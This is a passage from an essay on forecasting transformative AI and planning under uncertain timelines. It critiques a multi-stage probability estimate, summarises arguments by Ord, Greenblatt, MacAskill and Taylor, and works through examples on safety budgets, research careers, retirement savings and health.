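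That check shows that multiplying many stages doesn't have to give a tiny number, but it doesn't show that the 2043 figures are right. Cheap AI and enough chips, for instance, are closely connected, because efficient algorithms reduce both the cost of an hour's work and the number of chips the world needs. For closely connected stages, the paper suggests keeping only the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. Doing this for the five technical stages leaves 16%, and multiplying by the chances of avoiding each of the five disruptions gives 6%, which is fifteen times the original estimate but still low.

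The 16% depends heavily on how much computing a human mind requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least ten thousand times Kurzweil's figure, and thought AI would probably need an amount within a factor of ten thousand of that. AI has since done expert work in mathematics and software without hardware on that scale, so the estimates for the first three stages now look much too low. The remaining disagreement is mostly about robots, factories and politics. Even if the first three stages were certain, the probabilities of the other seven would multiply to only 10%.

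In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected to its handling of those risks. The reader argued that if the technical stages are so unlikely by 2043, any success will probably come just before the deadline, which leaves hardly any time for a war or pandemic to interfere afterwards. Sanders replied that expensive or limited AGI would come well before the transformative kind, leaving time for disruption in between. This is reasonable if AGI comes late in the period. But a five-year war delay makes AGI miss 2043 only if it was otherwise due after 2038, and the paper advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of these risks substantially. The paper's list also has no stage for events that could speed AI up, such as a race between governments, so political events can only lower its overall probability.

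Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubt that early AI will speed up the rest much. Steam engines helped to mine the coal that powered them, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. Chip-design software produced no jump in Moore's law. They argue that unwillingness to spend money limits technical progress more than a shortage of clever people does. This is still a good argument about factories and power plants, but it is weaker for AI research, which already seems to have sped up at Anthropic, well before AI could do nearly all jobs cheaply.

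Their 0.4% is also not an estimate of the chance that superhuman AI will exist. An AI that outdid every scientist would still fail their test if it cost $1,000 an hour or had no robots. Good's intelligence explosion might need only the $1,000-an-hour AI, so someone could accept the 0.4% and still expect his version of the singularity by 2043.

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by working with dates instead of stages that either succeed or fail. The delay rule also gives the latest unaided date that would still let a technology arrive by 2045, which is A + (2045 − A)/f. The table applies this to brain nanobots with f = 0.42, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. It uses a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2045, and represents each period by one typical year. It also uses a 10% chance that nanobots would arrive unaided by 2060 and 50% by 2100, and interpolates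 between those years.

| When AI arrives | Chance | Latest unaided date that still allows 2045 | Chance that nanobots make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 (typically 2028) | 50% | 2068 | 18% |
| 2031–2045 (typically 2035) | 40% | 2059 | 10% |
| After 2045 | 10% | no merger by 2045 | 0% |

Weighting the rows gives the merger about a 13% chance of happening by 2045, close to the 10% in the earlier example. The result depends mainly on f. The chance falls to about 6% if f is 0.64 and rises to about 40% if f is 0.2.

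## Making plans when the date is uncertain

Most decisions depend on whether some narrower change will come, when it will come, or in what order several changes will come, rather than on the merger. A single date such as 2045 doesn't separate these three questions, and a 13% chance of a merger by then isn't enough to decide what to do this year.

### Whether, in what order, and when

People can be fairly sure that something will happen and have little idea when. Suppose a planner accepts that AI has a 50% chance of matching top experts by about 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045. She is nearly certain it will happen within twenty years, but she can't say whether it will happen in the current American presidential term or four terms later.

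The order of events can also be clearer than their dates. AI will almost certainly match experts before nanobots link anyone's brain to a computer, and skilled robots will probably come in between. This order stays the same whether AI matches experts in 2028 or 2040.

A ministry deciding whether to hire people who can test advanced AI only needs to know whether such AI is likely. A research council choosing between computers for drug design and clinics for drug trials needs to know which technology will come first, because if AI does, there will be plenty of designs and too few clinics to test them. A company that borrows for ten years against future sales of household robots needs to know the date, and so does a 60-year-old deciding how fast to spend her savings.

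The date of a development is harder to predict than its likelihood or its place in the order of events, so a plan that doesn't depend on the date is safer. For example, a robotics company could lease robots to factories that already want them, then expand into homes when the machines are good enough.

### Ord's argument for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord argues for spreading a forecast over many years. Well-informed people still disagree after long argument, and they bring different knowledge from fields such as AI, economics and psychology. When two experts disagree, each is about equally likely to be the one who sees less clearly, and a very narrow forecast doesn't account for that. Forecasters known for early dates also give wide ranges. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current presidential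 term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. By that forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, worried that forecasters such as Kokotajlo have modelled the fast scenarios in detail and the slow ones hardly at all. If so, the late part of their range mostly reflects their uncertainty. Planners still have a reason to keep the range wide, but it is little evidence of how likely any particular late year is.

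Ord warns governments against two mistakes. The first is picking whichever date suits them because experts disagree. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because experts also consider it credible that it won't. The second is waiting for the experts to agree, which Ord doesn't expect until the change has nearly arrived, when only crude responses will be possible. A sensible mayor would write an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and also start earthworks that could divert the lava if it erupts in ten.

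Ord also recommends hedging by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments hedge far too little. People who already work on AI safety may have the opposite problem of planning almost entirely for an early date.

If AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035, American export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, a crash might have wiped out today's leading AI companies, and unemployment might have made slowing AI a popular policy. Plans for late dates therefore shouldn't depend on who runs the leading companies or the White House now. Anyone who campaigns on a single early year also risks losing credibility if that year passes and the prediction hasn't come true, since most people treat a named year as a deadline.

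### Five years for a book

Ord's best-known example is his own decision whether to write another book. He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to find a publisher, write and print it, and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five (his median is 2038). The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern.

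This calculation slightly overstates the book's value, because readers use the book for some years after it comes out. Suppose the 20% risk over five years continues at the same rate, and the book would be useful for ten years from year five. On average, it keeps about 65% of its value. A quick project that would be useful for ten years from year one keeps about 77%, so the book's disadvantage relative to the quick project is still only about a sixth.

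People often have two options that differ by much more than a sixth. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. By 2026 it had more than 10,000 members, and he thinks it had done thousands of times as much good as he could have done through his own donations. Research fields, companies and political movements can grow in the same way, and so can an official's influence as she rises through a government. Ord guesses that about half the people whose best plan takes five to ten years to produce results should keep to it after allowing for AI.

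An earlier date reduces a project's expected value more. If AI has an even chance of overtaking a project before it produces results, its expected value is halved, so the project is worth choosing only if it would otherwise be more than twice as valuable as an alternative without that risk.

### Mistakes that distort a plan's timing

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord also points out that forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's give the date when companies *could* build advanced AI, while most planners need to know when it *will* exist. If companies could build it in 2030 but a treaty delayed it until 2040, someone who had planned for 2030 would have neglected ten years of useful work.

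People also tend to treat the current benchmark as the last one. Ord used to assume that AI was about one benchmark away from general intelligence, and now thinks there could be ten more. Trends in task length have the same problem, because nobody knows how long the tasks have to be. Some inputs to AI also can't keep growing as they have. For example, chipmakers can switch production from phone chips to AI chips only once, and after that they have to build new factories.

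A very intelligent system won't necessarily be able to do every job as soon as it exists. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run Apple. He guesses that it would need between six months and twenty years to learn senior jobs, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could learn faster by pooling what they learn, but they couldn't gain experience of a once-in-a-decade crisis until one happened. A planner who cares about changes in the economy should therefore add some delay to any forecast of when AI will become that intelligent.

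The last of these mistakes is letting the fear of feeling foolish discourage long projects. Starting a book is the right decision if it has an 80% chance of coming out in time and would do much more good than the alternatives, even though its author will feel foolish if transformative AI arrives while the book is at the printer.

### The case for concentrating on early dates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Ord that forecasts should be broad but thought most people working on AI should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that effort achieves more if AI comes early, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. He expected most work aimed at early dates to remain useful if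 AI came late.

Some work is useful only if AI comes late. Short projects of this kind, such as a report that takes six months to write, can wait, because they would be wasted if AI came early and there will still be time for them if it comes late. Slower work, such as training a generation of researchers, has to start sooner because it can't be done in the final year.

Ord accepted Greenblatt's reasons but said they apply mainly to people already working on AI safety. Someone with an even chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 would gain little by dropping that plan to look for something useful to do by next spring.

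*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It examines how much a given effort achieves in each, which it calls leverage. Later dates give people time to learn more and to build up money and staff. The effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large.

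MacAskill and Taylor add to Greenblatt's list that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the rest of the future then goes well. They each estimated the chance of a very good future, assuming no takeover. Taylor gave 21% for the 2027 scenario and 27% for 2035, and MacAskill gave 4.4% and 6.8%. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario by Taylor's estimates and 54% more by MacAskill's, so concentrating on 2027 makes sense only for someone who can reduce the risk by at least that much more in the 2027 scenario. Both gave a much lower chance for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

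MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that these figures are guesses and that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Taylor's four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 16%, but the table gives 14%. Their advice is still reasonable. People who can start work on takeover risk immediately should lean towards early dates. Funders should lean towards the mid-2030s, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways should think about 2045.

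### Probability multiplied by influence

The disagreement fits into one formula:

value of effort = chance of the scenario × influence per unit of effort × worth of success

Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and a year's work reduces the danger three times as much if AI arrives early.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Influence per unit of effort | 3 | 1 |
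| Value if success is worth the same in both | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Value if success is worth 29% more in the late scenario | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value if success is worth 54% more in the late scenario | 0.90 | 1.08 |

If the early and late scenarios have equal worth, preparing for early arrival is the better choice, even though early arrival is less likely. With Taylor's figure of 29%, the two choices are equally good, and with MacAskill's 54%, preparing for late arrival is better.

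In the table, work for one scenario is assumed to be useless in the other. If work aimed at early dates instead keeps half its influence when AI comes late, it gains another 0.35 in the equal-worth case, for a total of 1.25. With MacAskill's figure the total is 1.44, still more than the 1.08 for work aimed at late dates. Greenblatt's case therefore depends heavily on his claim that early work transfers well. A slow project can still be worth more if its influence grows. If that influence triples by the time a late AI arrives, the project is worth 2.1, even without any adjustment for the worth of success.

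### A government with money for AI safety and medicine

A government has to divide its AI safety budget between preparing for an early singularity and preparing for a late one. Early preparation includes writing emergency plans and hiring staff who can test models, while preparation for a later date includes training researchers, looking for new ways to make AI safe, and developing the inspections that a treaty would need.

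The first few million dollars usually achieve more than the next few. Suppose that four times the money does only twice as much good. With the table's values of 0.9 and 0.7, the best share for early dates is 0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.7²), or 62%. The government may have the probabilities wrong, so it should also check how each budget would perform if they were different:

| True chance of early arrival | Everything on early dates | 62% early, 38% late | Everything on late dates |
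|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 83% | 95% |
| 30% | 79% | 100% | 61% |
| 50% | 95% | 94% | 32% |

*Each figure is a share of the best result possible at that probability.*

The mixed budget always achieves at least 83% of the best possible result, while either extreme can achieve as little as 32%. The exact split depends on invented numbers, but a mixed budget will do reasonably well whenever extra money brings diminishing returns and the date is uncertain.

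In medical research, choosing which work to do first matters more than predicting when AI will arrive. If AI makes drug design ten times faster, a year of design work done now will save only about five weeks later, but a year spent following patients will still save a full year. A ten-year study of ageing that starts in 2027 will have results in 2037. If the government waits for expert-level AI in 2032 before starting the study, it will get them in 2042, however capable the AI is. So even a minister who trusts the 2029 forecast should not cancel slow studies in the expectation that AI will soon do them better. The government should protect long-running patient studies, stored blood samples and trial clinics, and be more willing to delay projects that are mostly computation.

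If independent inspectors with full access to company data find that AI research is accelerating sharply, the government should move safety money towards projects that prepare for an early arrival. If rapid growth in computing power hasn't produced transformative AI by the early 2030s, more money should go to projects that take longer, since Ord thinks the delay would suggest AI needs new ideas as well as more chips. In medicine, a blood test that reliably predicted survival would justify moving money from long follow-up studies to trials of new treatments.

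### A researcher with a quick project and a long one

Multiplier, a newsletter from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, works through a similar choice. Someone who wants to influence AI policy can start work in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, she can expect seven years of work without the degree. With it, she can expect five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is also worth seven, so the two options look equal.

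The newsletter then replaces the date with an estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Greenblatt puts 15% of that importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. So even a forecaster with early dates expects 60% of the importance to fall after 2032. By taking the degree, the student loses all her influence on the first 15%, but her work on the next 45% improves by 40%. That is a gain of 0.4 × 45, or 18 points, against a loss of 15, which leaves her three points ahead. This assumes that the degree makes no difference after 2036.

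But if work before 2029 has three times the influence of work in the following eight years, she loses 45 points and gains 18. The degree stops being worthwhile once early work has more than 1.2 times the influence. The threefold figure comes from an internal 2024 survey with a slightly different question, so it can't settle such a close case.

It can settle cases that aren't close. Even with the threefold figure, a two-year investment breaks even if it doubles what the researcher achieves in 2029–2036. She should therefore take the long project if it is several times as valuable as the quick one, and the quick project if the long one is only somewhat more valuable. That rule works for most plausible dates. She can also reduce the risk by designing the long project to produce something useful each year.

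A researcher who trusts the 2028 forecast would abandon a project that could have founded a new field, but if she trusts the 2045 forecast, she would spend years preparing for decisions that others had already made. She should change her plan if AI agents start completing open-ended projects in her field to a standard that experienced researchers accept. A long project that AI could finish in a week is no longer worth much, unless it depends on waiting, personal trust or access to people.

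### Savings and health when longer life may be coming

Kurzweil now expects longevity escape velocity in about 2032, having pushed back his prediction more than once. If it would come in 2100 without AI's help, AI arrives in 2030 and f is 0.64, it comes in about 2075. If f is 0.3, it comes in 2051. A woman who is 60 in 2026 would be 109 in 2075 and 85 in 2051.

If she trusts the 2032 date, she may think she only has to survive six more years, and spend her savings on unproven treatments in the hope of living that long. She may also stop saving because she expects AI to make everyone rich. But a longer life costs more. Suppose she needs $30,000 a year from her savings, which earn 2% a year after inflation. Her savings would have to be about $530,000 to last 22 years, $820,000 to last 40 and $1.5 million to last forever. So the more confident people are about life extension, the more they should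 save.

Saving also helps if AI arrives early and takes her job, or if nothing much changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* includes saving and investing among the ways people can prepare for AGI, along with learning useful skills. An inflation-linked pension that pays until death suits her particularly well, because she doesn't have to guess how long she will live. But it depends on the insurer or the state being able to pay if everyone else lives longer too.

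She can look after her health without a forecast. Treating high blood pressure, lowering cholesterol and not smoking reduce her risk of dying now and improve her chances of being alive when better treatments arrive. A lasting 20% reduction in her risk of death is roughly equivalent to being two and a half years younger. If she put off a proven treatment because she expected a better one in 2032, she would give up a known benefit to wait for a treatment whose expected date has already slipped.

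A successful large trial of an anti-ageing drug would be a good reason for her to plan for a much longer life. Another sign would be insurers cutting the yearly income they offer 60-year-olds for the same lump sum by more than interest rates explain. Insurers lose money on these contracts when customers live longer than expected, so they have a strong reason to notice rising lifespans.
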